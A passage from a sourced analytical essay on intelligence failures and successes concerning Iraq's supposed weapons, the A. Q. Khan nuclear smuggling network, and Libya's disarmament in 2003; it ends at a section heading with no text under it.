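In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed that it had biological weapons, mobile plants for making more, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, reported in 2005 that these judgments were all wrong. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces the error partly to 1991, when analysts were surprised to learn how much of the nuclear program they had missed.

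US intelligence analysts, who had missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, did not overreact at once. As late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding it. But they assumed that Iraq wanted to, and over time they grew so sure of this that they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. Some treated evidence against the assumption as further evidence of Iraqi deception.

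Analysts had reason to fear another underestimate, since Bollfrass found underestimates to be far more common than overestimates. But a country that has hidden its weapons well can look the same from outside as a country that has none, and Iraq's record made analysts too quick to assume it was hiding weapons.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence about trucks fitted out to produce biological weapons. Nearly everything American agencies believed about these mobile plants came from him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated his reports without trying to validate them. The commission criticized this failure in findings reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). The CIA could not interview him until a year after the invasion, according to the Los Angeles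 Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*.

Curveball had invented his story about mobile weapons plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that postwar investigators found he had been outside Iraq at some of the times when he claimed to have done weapons work there. Signs of trouble with his account had appeared well before October 2002, but CIA analysts resisted them because the account matched what they already believed. Mobile plants would also have explained why nobody had found a fixed one. In January 2003, Bush described the mobile laboratories in his State of the Union address.

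Pasechnik and the engineer who revealed the calutrons had also told surprising stories, but theirs explained evidence that others had already collected, while Curveball's had little independent evidence behind it. The commission noticed a related problem in the president's daily intelligence briefings, where repeated reports from a single source could look like confirmation.

### The aluminum tubes

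In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons advised that they were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq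 had copied. The agency refused, on the grounds that it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be made to work in centrifuges, but they would have worked badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to get enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many machines. The CIA and the Army center nevertheless dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, so almost nothing Iraq said about rockets after that could have counted in its favor.

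Some of the evidence was puzzling. Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than a rocket seemed to need, yet accepted cruder ones made at home. Postwar investigators concluded that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly because their rockets were inaccurate and they feared being blamed, reasons a foreign analyst could hardly have guessed.

The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on other purchases, activity at suspect sites, the reassembly of nuclear staff, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Those reports rested largely on forged documents about Niger. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main conclusion.

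### The unaccounted-for stocks

For each kind of weapon, UNSCOM tried to reconcile what Iraq had made or imported with what it had used, lost or destroyed. In 1996 it told the Security Council that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities" were still unaccounted for (United Nations, 1996). When inspections ended for good in 2003, the unresolved items included about 1.6 tonnes of VX and about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium.

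These remainders were easy to mistake for hidden weapons, but some of the larger figures described only what Iraq could have made. In October 1995 UNSCOM calculated that two chemicals Iraq had acquired would have been enough for more than 400 tonnes of VX, and it found no conclusive evidence that Iraq had disposed of them. That was a good reason to keep asking, but it did not mean that Iraq had that much VX. For biological weapons, UNSCOM could not draw up a balance at all. It conceded in a United Nations (1999) report that it had "no firm basis for either side."

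Iraq's imports of growth medium were much better evidence in 1995 than the gaps in its records were in 2002. In 1995 the question was whether Iraq had ever made biological weapons. The imports had no plausible civilian use, and Iraq had forged documents to explain them. By 2002 the question was whether Iraq still had weapons. Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping proof, so its records would have had gaps whether or not any weapons remained.

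### What inspectors and investigators found

Inspectors returned in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for the inspectors to interview. His teams found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometers. The IAEA concluded that the aluminum tubes were probably for rockets, and UN inspectors gathered evidence that contradicted Curveball's account. By the time the invasion began in March 2003, the IAEA and the UN inspectors had better answers on both questions than most American agencies.

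Vice President Dick Cheney had drawn a different lesson from Kamel's case, saying it showed that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did. He overlooked the July 1995 admission, which UNSCOM had obtained without Kamel. Bush also cited Kamel in a speech in October 2002. In March 2003, Democracy Now! reported that *Newsweek* had obtained the transcript in which Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. His statement did not prove that the weapons were gone, but anyone citing him as a reliable witness should have mentioned it.

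After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It found no stocks of biological weapons, no mobile plants and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991 and that its ability to do so had steadily decayed, though Saddam remained interested in reviving the program if sanctions ended.

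In Britain, the Butler Review of July 2004 found that the government's public dossier had made the strongest claims the available intelligence could support, without making clear how thin that intelligence was. It also found a tendency to overreact to earlier errors. The US commission likewise faulted American agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, although it relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts.

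The commission doubted that even a well-placed spy would have settled the matter. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons. Other Iraqi officials could have told a foreign government in good faith that the weapons still existed. Kamel knew that weapons had been destroyed and said so in 1995, but he had no documents to prove it.

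## The A. Q. Khan network

In 2002, American and British intelligence agencies had a largely accurate picture of Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear business, even though they wrongly believed that Iraq had hidden weapons. Khan, who ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory until 2001, had been selling centrifuge technology since the late 1980s. His customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. Unlike Biopreparat or Iraq's calutron program, the business was not the work of a single government, and much of the manufacturing was done in ordinary workshops whose staff did not know what they were making.

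### From buyer to seller

Khan was a metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo without the proper clearance, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). After India's nuclear test in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year, Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate secret German centrifuge documents and left him alone with them for 16 days.

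Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The contacts may have mattered as much as the blueprints, because Pakistan had to buy many parts abroad. Bhutto gave him control of enrichment in July 1976, and his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also moving to a better centrifuge, which left it with surplus machines of the older type. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Khan and his associates began exporting to make money and to give their foreign partners more business. They think pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology also motivated Khan.

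Western governments missed Khan's shift from buying for Pakistan to supplying other countries. They knew he was illicitly buying centrifuge parts for Pakistan, so they assumed his extra orders were for Pakistan too. "We were very slow," James Lawler, the former CIA officer who led the operation against Khan, said in a November 2025 interview, according to The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*. The CIA had taken Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but had not imagined that he would start supplying others.

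Khan was not very discreet. From 1987 his laboratory published technical centrifuge papers that Western governments would have classified. Albright and Hinderstein count these papers among the first hints that he would share such knowledge, and suspect they also served as advertising. In 1999 the Pakistani government published an advertisement that listed gas centrifuges among the equipment for sale.

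### The known sales

| Country | Dates | What Khan's network supplied or offered | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | Deal in 1987, deliveries from about 1989 to 1995 | Centrifuge designs, parts and about 500 older machines | Pakistan says that deliveries ended in 1991 |
| Iraq | Late 1990 | An offer of a bomb design and help with centrifuges | Iraq apparently bought nothing |
| North Korea | From about 1997 to 2001 or later | Probably designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers | Dates and quantities |
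| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | Part of a complete enrichment plant, and a bomb design | Who supplied the uranium |
| Syria and Egypt | 1990s or later | Offers of help | Whether Syria accepted anything |

Sources link a payment of about $3 million from Iran to two different deals. Treverton and Arms give $3 million as the price of the 1987 deal in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. Khan's chief middleman told Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 or 1995. The money arrived in two briefcases at an apartment in Dubai where Khan stayed. Iran may have paid similar sums twice, or later writers may have attached one payment to the wrong deal.

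The centrifuges gave Iran little capacity. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that in a year, 500 of them could have produced about a quarter of the material needed for one bomb. The designs were more valuable because Iran could use them to build its own centrifuges.

The evidence on North Korea is the weakest. Khan went there at least 13 times, and his laboratory was developing a missile with North Korean help. Pakistan was short of foreign currency in 1996, so paying in centrifuge technology instead of cash would have been attractive. Iraq turned down Khan's offer because its officials suspected a sting.

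### How the business worked

Khan's position in Pakistan protected him. Most Pakistanis regarded him as a national hero, and programs under the Ministry of Defense were exempt from the normal export rules. Some of the centrifuges for Libya left Pakistan by air. Lawler said Khan had some Pakistani generals and leaders on his payroll, but did not think this made the sales government policy.

The middlemen were mostly people who had sold Khan equipment for Pakistan's own program. The most important was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, who met Khan after winning a contract in 1985 to supply his laboratory with air conditioners. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a long account of the network based largely on statements by Tahir, who described a loose group without a rigid hierarchy. Another longtime supplier was Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer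 whose sons Urs and Marco joined the business.

Libya's order was too large to fill from Pakistan's surplus. Libya wanted 10,000 of the newer centrifuges, each with about 100 different parts, or roughly a million parts in all. The network divided the work among about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the machines. A factory in Malaysia made simpler aluminum parts.

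Most of these goods went first to Dubai with papers that misstated their final user. Middlemen there repackaged them and sent them on to Libya. A manufacturer or customs officer in the country of origin therefore saw only an ordinary sale to a trading company in the Gulf.

The division of labor compartmentalized knowledge of the network, even though many participants had no idea they were keeping a secret. It also made the parts hard to recognize for an investigator who did not already know about the network. Malaysian nuclear experts who later examined photographs of the aluminum parts could not confirm that they belonged to centrifuges, because many other machines might use similar parts.

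Treverton and Arms point out that the Libyan order also put the network at greater risk of exposure, because Khan had to bring in more people to fill it and any of them could talk.

### Dutch suspicions and a disputed request

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work in 1972, because he was asking about technology unrelated to his job. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw secret documents at Khan's home and warned the company. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an account by the Dutch political party SP, Veerman recalls being told to burn letters and keep quiet. Khan's employer moved him away from enrichment work in October 1975, but the authorities let him leave the country two months later.

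Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan, Dawn reported in *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Lubbers said the Americans wanted to follow Khan and learn more, and that they made a similar request in 1986.

Lubbers's claim is plausible but unproven. He was in a position to know, and a State Department spokesman did not deny it, saying only that it concerned "events long in the past," according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*. But Lubbers was speaking 30 years later, and Rediff (2005) quotes him as saying "I think" before explaining the Americans' reasoning. According to the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, The New York Times had already reported two such requests but had placed them in the late 1970s and the 1980s. A request in 1975 could have let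 Khan escape, but he was already in Pakistan by the late 1970s, so a later request could only have affected the attempt to prosecute him.

The Dutch attempt to prosecute Khan began after the German television channel ZDF reported in 1979 that he had sought bomb-related information at Urenco. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had never received a proper summons. Dawn reported that the judge who had sentenced him later asked for the files and learned that they had disappeared from the court's archive.

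Whatever the CIA asked for in 1975, Khan was stealing secrets for Pakistan at the time, and the agency had no reason to foresee that he would sell them to other countries a decade later.

### The Iranian sale

The CIA knew by 1989 that Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran in 1987, according to Treverton and Arms. American analysts thought the sale was isolated or had led nowhere. They became more confident of this in the 1990s, when Iran developed nuclear contacts with Russia that seemed more important. IAEA investigators later found that Khan had remained Iran's main supplier throughout the decade.

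Gregory Treverton, one of the article's two writers, chaired the US National Intelligence Council under President Obama, so he may well know what the analysts believed. But the article cites no documents. Albright and Hinderstein place the first Western suspicions slightly later, in the early 1990s, though they also report that little followed.

The United States also had other priorities. It cut off aid to Pakistan over the enrichment plant in April 1979 but needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Lawler blames the slow response on limited resources and competing Cold War crises, and says stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a central task for the CIA only in the 1990s.

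### Inside the network

In SPYSCAPE's *Special Relationships, Part 3*, Lawler dates the operation against Khan to late 1997 or early 1998. He decided that to defeat people who were spreading nuclear technology, he would have to become one of them. His team set up foreign companies that seemed to sell equipment for weapons programs, and members of Khan's network approached these companies within a few months. The companies also supplied deliberately faulty equipment. No more than ten people at CIA headquarters worked on the project full time.

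American agencies began monitoring Khan's communications in 2000, according to Gertz (2004). British analysts concluded early that year that the scattered clues of the 1990s belonged to a single international network. By March 2002 they knew that Khan controlled the network through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia.

The CIA also recruited the Tinners. Mian's *The Low Politics of Nonproliferation* summarizes the account in *Fallout* (2011), by the journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz. In 1999 Urs Tinner was in debt and working three jobs when his father offered him work with Khan in Dubai. Soon afterward a CIA officer called "Mad Dog," Lawler's nickname, began paying him $500 or $1,000 at a time. Friedrich and Marco joined the payroll in December 2002.

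The family gave the CIA shipping invoices, plans for an entire enrichment plant and blueprints for two nuclear weapons. They also sold the agency two of the newer centrifuges for half a million dollars. The CIA may have paid several million dollars in all, a small sum for documents and machines it could check independently.

Accounts of how Lawler won people over differ in tone. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, introducing an interview with Frantz, describes the recruitment of a Swiss machinist with "drinks, dinners and blackmail." In a podcast from The Steady State, Lawler recalls an older member of the network who told his wife he had agreed "because I trust Jim." Lawler adds that he never recruited a happy person, which fits Urs Tinner's circumstances.

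### From Shah Alam to Taranto

In December 2001 Tahir ordered about 25,000 aluminum parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, whose factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. Laufer puts the order at $13 million. The Malaysian police, who had the company's records, put it at 13 million ringgit, about a quarter as much.

Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Urs Tinner became the factory's technical consultant in April 2002 and set up its machines. He collected his drawings as soon as each part was finished and erased the copies on the computer. The staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

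SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, while the CIA watched. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which summarizes a press report, describes satellites following five containers from Malaysia to Dubai in August. In Dubai, handlers relabeled the contents as "used machinery" and moved the containers to the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya.

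After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, American officials asked its owner for help. The ship changed course for the Italian port of Taranto with the agreement of Germany and Italy and with a US warship nearby. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, gives the date as October 3, 2003, and the Malaysian police give October 4. The ship may have arrived on one day and been searched the next.

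The searchers removed five containers. The Malaysian police list adds up to about 25,400 parts, which Laufer reports were for 1,000 centrifuges. Lawler recalled "hundreds of thousands" of components, which is probably much too high.

Writers credit the discovery of the shipment to different agencies. Michael Smith, a historian of intelligence interviewed by SPYSCAPE, says that a British agent inside the network revealed it. Gertz emphasizes a communication that the US National Security Agency intercepted in early October. But Tobey describes American leaders preparing for the seizure in late September, so if he is right, the intercept can't have been the first warning. The agencies probably had several sources for the same shipment.

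Urs Tinner left SCOPE that October and took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. The Malaysian police thought he was trying to remove all trace of himself. The CIA had timed his departure to match the seizure, according to the journalist Ron Suskind (summarized in Arms Control Wonk, 2006). German newspapers identified Tinner as a CIA informant in early 2005.

The operation missed some of the equipment bound for Libya. Tahir told police that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship went on to Libya, and that another shipment of electrical equipment arrived two weeks later. In March 2004 another container of centrifuge parts reached Libya, which reported it to the Americans and the IAEA.

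The Malaysian police cited Tahir's first two claims as reasons to be skeptical of the seizure. Their report was politically delicate because the prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent company, according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*. The police cleared SCOPE's managers of knowing what the parts were for. But the IAEA confirmed that the March container arrived, so some shipments did get through.

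Officials also argued over who deserved the credit. The Bush administration presented the seizure as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among governments to intercept such cargoes. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with the seizure. Tobey thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened without the initiative, but was easier because Germany and Italy had already joined.

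### Confession and pardon

Seizing the ship would warn Khan, so President Bush first arranged for Tenet to see Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Tenet and Musharraf met in a New York hotel on September 25, 2003. Tenet showed him drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them. An accusation of treason was more likely to move a Pakistani leader than a complaint about nuclear proliferation.

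Musharraf thanked Tenet and said he would take care of it, according to Tobey. In Lawler's account, reported in Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), Musharraf was furious and threatened to kill Khan. (SPYSCAPE dates the meeting to December but also links it to the UN General Assembly, where leaders gather in September.) The news probably did not completely surprise Musharraf, who had forced Khan out of the laboratory in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions about Khan's dealings were a critical reason.

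Musharraf still took more than four months to act publicly. Meanwhile, the IAEA was asking about Pakistani links to Iran's program. In December, Libya renounced its weapons programs and began to describe what it had bought. Early in 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told Musharraf that the United States would go public within weeks.

On February 4, 2004, Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television. He said he had started the sales himself and called them an error of judgment. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

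Many experts doubt that Khan acted alone, because military staff from his laboratory traveled with him to North Korea. Khan claimed that a former army chief had known of the North Korean deal, but the general denied this. Pakistan allowed the IAEA to send written questions but did not let foreign investigators interview Khan, who died in October 2021.

### Watching or stopping

Tenet defended the decision to wait, arguing that acting on the first evidence would have removed only the visible part of the network and allowed the rest to rebuild. By watching, the CIA could trace its finances, factories and customers and then destroy it "root and branch." British officials delayed for the same reason, and because the surveillance was revealing other countries' nuclear programs. Arrests followed on three continents. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, called the operation "the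 closest thing I have ever seen to a perfect intelligence operation."

Collins and Frantz argue that since the 1970s the CIA had given the same excuse for waiting, that it wanted "more information, more evidence, more time." They say this was partly because the agency stayed in charge as long as the task was spying. Meanwhile, Khan sold Iran much of what it needed to enrich uranium, and bomb designs were on the market. Collins and Frantz's publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes the eventual success as "too little, too late."

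They also accuse the CIA of misleading the IAEA and obstructing a Swiss criminal investigation to protect the Tinners. Under American pressure, the Swiss government destroyed 1.9 tons of paper and 1.3 terabytes of data police had collected from the family. The CIA kept a copy, but Swiss investigators lost evidence that might have revealed more about the network.

The critics' case is strongest for the years from 1989 to 1997. The CIA knew of a sale to Iran but had not yet begun its operation inside the network, so the need to protect that operation cannot explain why so little was done. Most of the known deliveries to Iran also came in those years.

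Waiting is easier to defend after 2000, but deliveries continued in the meantime. Libya received two sample machines in September 2000, nearly two tons of uranium gas in 2001, and the bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002. North Korea may have received more equipment in the same period. British analysts were seriously worried about Libya's progress by January 2003, nine months before the seizure.

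Libya later gave up its equipment, so the delay did less lasting harm there than it might have. But nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a design. The CIA's faulty equipment may have slowed some customers, though its effect is hard to judge from outside.

### A possible fourth customer

Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, and investigators do not know the purpose of every trip. Egypt apparently turned him down. Pakistani investigators concluded that his middlemen had offered help to Syria but never provided it, a finding that Albright and Hinderstein treated with caution. They also mentioned possible offers to Saudi Arabia and suspicions that someone in the network helped al-Qaeda. This evidence does not establish that the network had a fourth customer.

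The missing parts are another reason for doubt. Laufer wrote in 2005 that investigators had still not found the source of some necessary centrifuge components, and that Libya had warned the Americans that some of its orders had not arrived. The undelivered goods could have been lost, never made, or sent to someone else.

### The four dates

The network's export business dates from 1987, when Khan made his first known deal with Iran. His purchasing for Pakistan began more than a decade earlier and was public knowledge by 1979.

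The CIA had begun to suspect the exports by 1989, if Treverton and Arms are right. British analysts recognized in 2000 that the network existed, and they reached a confident assessment in March 2002, when they brought together what they knew of its structure and reach.

The network became public when Khan confessed in February 2004. Its export business had been hidden from the public for about 17 years, although American intelligence had known of its first sale for about 15 of those years.

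## Libya's programs and their renunciation in 2003

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up two secret weapons programs: a nuclear program that depended on the A. Q. Khan network and a more advanced chemical program. The United States had publicly accused Libya of making chemical weapons about five years after Libya ordered its first plant, but the nuclear program stayed out of public view for roughly two decades. The IAEA learned about the enrichment work from Libya itself.

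### Rabta and Tarhuna

In 1984 Libya hired companies from about a dozen countries to build what it called a pharmaceutical factory at Rabta, in the desert about 65 kilometers southwest of Tripoli. The main contractors were Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, and Ihsan Barbouti International, which operated from Britain.

As with Biopreparat, the cover story was partly true. About two-thirds of the main building held equipment for making ordinary medicines. The other third, behind a wall and with its own entrance, held a production line for sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon from the First World War that causes severe burns and blisters. Libyan officials later claimed that the drug workers did not know about the mustard line. This is hard to believe, since the line ran for more than a year. The workers more likely knew and kept quiet out of fear.

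In 1989 the United States accused Libya of making chemical weapons at Rabta and threatened to bomb the plant. Libya responded in March 1990 by faking a fire there, painting scorch marks on undamaged buildings and burning piles of tires. Libya shut down the mustard gas production line late that year and took it apart, but by then the plant had made almost 25 tonnes of the gas, much of it after the American accusation.

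The WMD Commission later noted that few visible features distinguish a chemical weapons plant from a civilian one, so satellite images alone could hardly have shown what Rabta was for. Outsiders had other ways to find out because Libya depended on so many foreign companies.

Libya may have had mustard before Rabta started production in 1989. Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* mentions reports that Libya dropped mustard bombs on Chadian forces in 1987. If the reports are right, Libya must have obtained that mustard elsewhere.

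In 1994 Libya began a second plant inside a mountain near Tarhuna, southeast of Tripoli. American officials publicized this one before Libya could finish it. In March 1996 the CIA director, John Deutch, told a Senate committee that it was "the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant." Gaddafi said the tunnels belonged to the Great Man-Made River, a huge project to carry water from under the southern desert to Libya's cities. In April a senior Pentagon official warned that the United States might use a nuclear weapon to destroy the site if necessary. Libya stopped work there late in 1996 and left the production equipment in its shipping crates.

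Libya's irrigation project was real, which made it useful as cover. Rumors that it hid weapons work were still circulating in April 2004, when IAEA inspectors visited a reservoir near Tarhuna and a pumping station. They found only waterworks, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004).

### Two decades of nuclear purchases

Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in July 1980. Some of its early nuclear activity was fairly open. It declared a Soviet-built research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli. Between 1978 and 1981 it bought 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, from Niger, and it reported the shipments that arrived after July 1980, as the agreement required. In 1982 it asked the IAEA for help making uranium fluorides, compounds used to make the gas for centrifuges.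 The agency declined but later provided some training in the chemistry.

Libya's secret nuclear work began in the early 1980s, when a European expert started helping Libyan scientists design a centrifuge. They still had no working centrifuge when the expert left in 1992. Between 1984 and 1990, scientists at Tajura irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the declared reactor and separated a tiny amount of plutonium from two of them, without telling the IAEA. Iraq had misused its own declared reactor in much the same way.

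Libya also ordered a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1984. The plant came in modules, without assembly or operating instructions and without the equipment Libya had ordered for making uranium gas. Libya stored the modules around Tripoli and did not assemble most of them until 1998.

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the program and turned to Khan for centrifuges. Nine months later it signed a treaty that would make Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that in 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type and parts for another 200. By October 2000 it had successfully tested a single machine, and it then began installing groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002 it moved the equipment for security reasons before any group was complete.

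By then Libya had also ordered 5,000 of the newer centrifuges, after receiving two samples in September 2000, and it later raised the order to 10,000. The order included the piping, power supplies and other equipment for a complete enrichment plant. Libya also bought a workshop that could support the program. Parts for the newer machines began arriving in large quantities in December 2002.

Libya's nuclear program was physically small. Much of it consisted of imported equipment in warehouses and workshops around Tripoli, and the conversion plant could be taken apart and driven from one suburb to another. This helps explain why, according to the WMD Commission, satellites and other technical sources contributed little to what American agencies knew about the program. The agencies' best information came from inside the Khan network.

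### Nine months of secret talks

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam contacted British intelligence. He said his father wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons programs in return for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Prime Minister Tony Blair persuaded President Bush to explore the offer.

The three governments kept the talks extremely secret because they feared that a leak would make Gaddafi back out. Robert Joseph, a White House official, ran the American side. Only the most senior State and Defense Department officials knew about the talks, and they received few details. British, American and Libyan intelligence officers met in London, Geneva and Tripoli between March and September. In September Gaddafi agreed in principle to let foreign experts visit, but the two sides made little progress in arranging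 the visits.

In early October American and European officials seized Libya-bound centrifuge parts from the ship *BBC China*. On October 7 American intelligence officers gave the Libyans photographs of the parts and a recording of a telephone call between Khan and Ma'atouq Mohamed Ma'atouq, who ran Libya's nuclear program. Twelve days later a team of 15 American and British experts arrived in Tripoli.

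The experts stayed until October 29. During that visit, Libyan officials admitted to only 1,500 chemical bombs. They later explained that they had not yet believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament. When the experts returned for the first 12 days of December, the Libyans took them to sites the CIA had not known about and showed them designs for a nuclear weapon.

On December 16, officials from the three countries spent six hours at a private club in London negotiating what Gaddafi would say. Three days later Libya's Foreign Ministry announced that the country would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programs "of its own free will," limit the range of its missiles and admit inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program* reports that the IAEA acknowledged a few days later that it had not known about the enrichment program.

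The United States and Britain moved quickly in case Gaddafi changed his mind. Their disarmament team reached Tripoli on January 18, 2004, and sent the weapon designs out of the country four days later. On January 27 a plane carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to the United States. The American energy secretary said this was about 5 percent of what the United States would eventually recover, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. By early March all the centrifuge equipment had left Libya except one late shipment, and bulldozers had crushed most of the chemical bombs.

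Between January and September the experts made five visits, going home after each one to translate documents and plan the next. In his announcement, Gaddafi had told officials throughout the government to cooperate, and the experts found most of them helpful. But junior officials were still afraid to open a sensitive site or hand over a document on their own authority, so Donald Mahley, the American official in charge in Libya, set up a committee with a few men close to Gaddafi who could give permission. Saddam Hussein's officials had also been afraid of disclosing too much, but UN inspectors in Iraq had no such arrangement.

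### What Libya had

The IAEA's reports, Salama's inventory and Libya's chemical declaration give the following quantities.

| Item | Quantity | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older centrifuges | 20 complete, and most parts for 200 more | Partly installed; never used with uranium, according to Libya |
| Newer centrifuges | 2 complete, about 4,000 casings and many other parts | Parts boxed and unopened; no rotors delivered |
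| Uranium gas | About 1.7 tonnes | Unused |
| Yellowcake | 2,263 tonnes | In 6,367 drums at Sabha, in the desert |
| Highly enriched reactor fuel | 16 kilograms unused | For the declared reactor at Tajura |
| Conversion plant | 1 | Tested, but never with uranium |
| Nuclear weapon papers | 1 set of documents and drawings | Never acted on, according to Libya |
| Mustard agent | 24.7 tonnes | In plastic jugs, many of them leaking |
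| Ingredients for chemical weapons | 1,390 tonnes | In storage |
| Chemical bombs | 3,563 | Unfilled |
| Missiles | 5 with a range of 800 kilometers; hundreds with a range of 300 | The longer-range type untested by Libya |

Libya was much further from a bomb than the number of centrifuge parts suggests. In March 2004 the US government displayed some of the equipment in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and referred to more than 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright objected that these were only casings without rotors, the fast-spinning parts that enrich the uranium and are among the hardest to make. The IAEA likewise found that the only rotors Libya had received for the newer centrifuges were those in two complete machines. By Salama's figures, Libya also had less than a third of the uranium gas needed for one bomb, and it had no way of making more.

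American intelligence had been more accurate about what Libya had bought than about what it could do with its purchases. The WMD Commission compared the agencies' earlier estimates with what inspectors found, and called their work on Libya mostly a "success story." The agencies had a fairly accurate picture of the nuclear equipment and had identified key people in the program. But a 2001 estimate gave 2007 as the earliest date for a Libyan nuclear weapon, eight years sooner than a 1999 estimate had. The agencies conceded in 2004 that the 2007 date had been unrealistic.

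The agencies also thought that Libya had made up to 100 tonnes of mustard, about four times the declared amount, and expected a small biological weapons program that inspectors never found. They underestimated some parts of the missile program and the number of chemical bombs, which they had put at about 1,000.

The commission blamed some of the overestimates on analysts' habit of treating purchases as working weapons, an error it had also found in the intelligence on Iraq. Before 1999 analysts had regarded Libya as "an inept bungler, the court jester among the band of nations" that wanted such weapons. New evidence of Libya's purchases then led them to assume the worst. Their earlier view was closer to the truth about Libya's technical ability, although it would have been a poor guide to how much Libya was about to buy.

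The American public had heard almost nothing about the centrifuges. A senior intelligence official told reporters in December 2003 that there had been signs of an enrichment program since the late 1990s. Yet the CIA's public report on the first half of 2003 mentioned only Libya's continuing interest in nuclear weapons and its "nuclear infrastructure upgrades." The agency had good reason to be vague, because a fuller account might have exposed its sources inside the Khan network.

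### What the disclosure revealed about the suppliers

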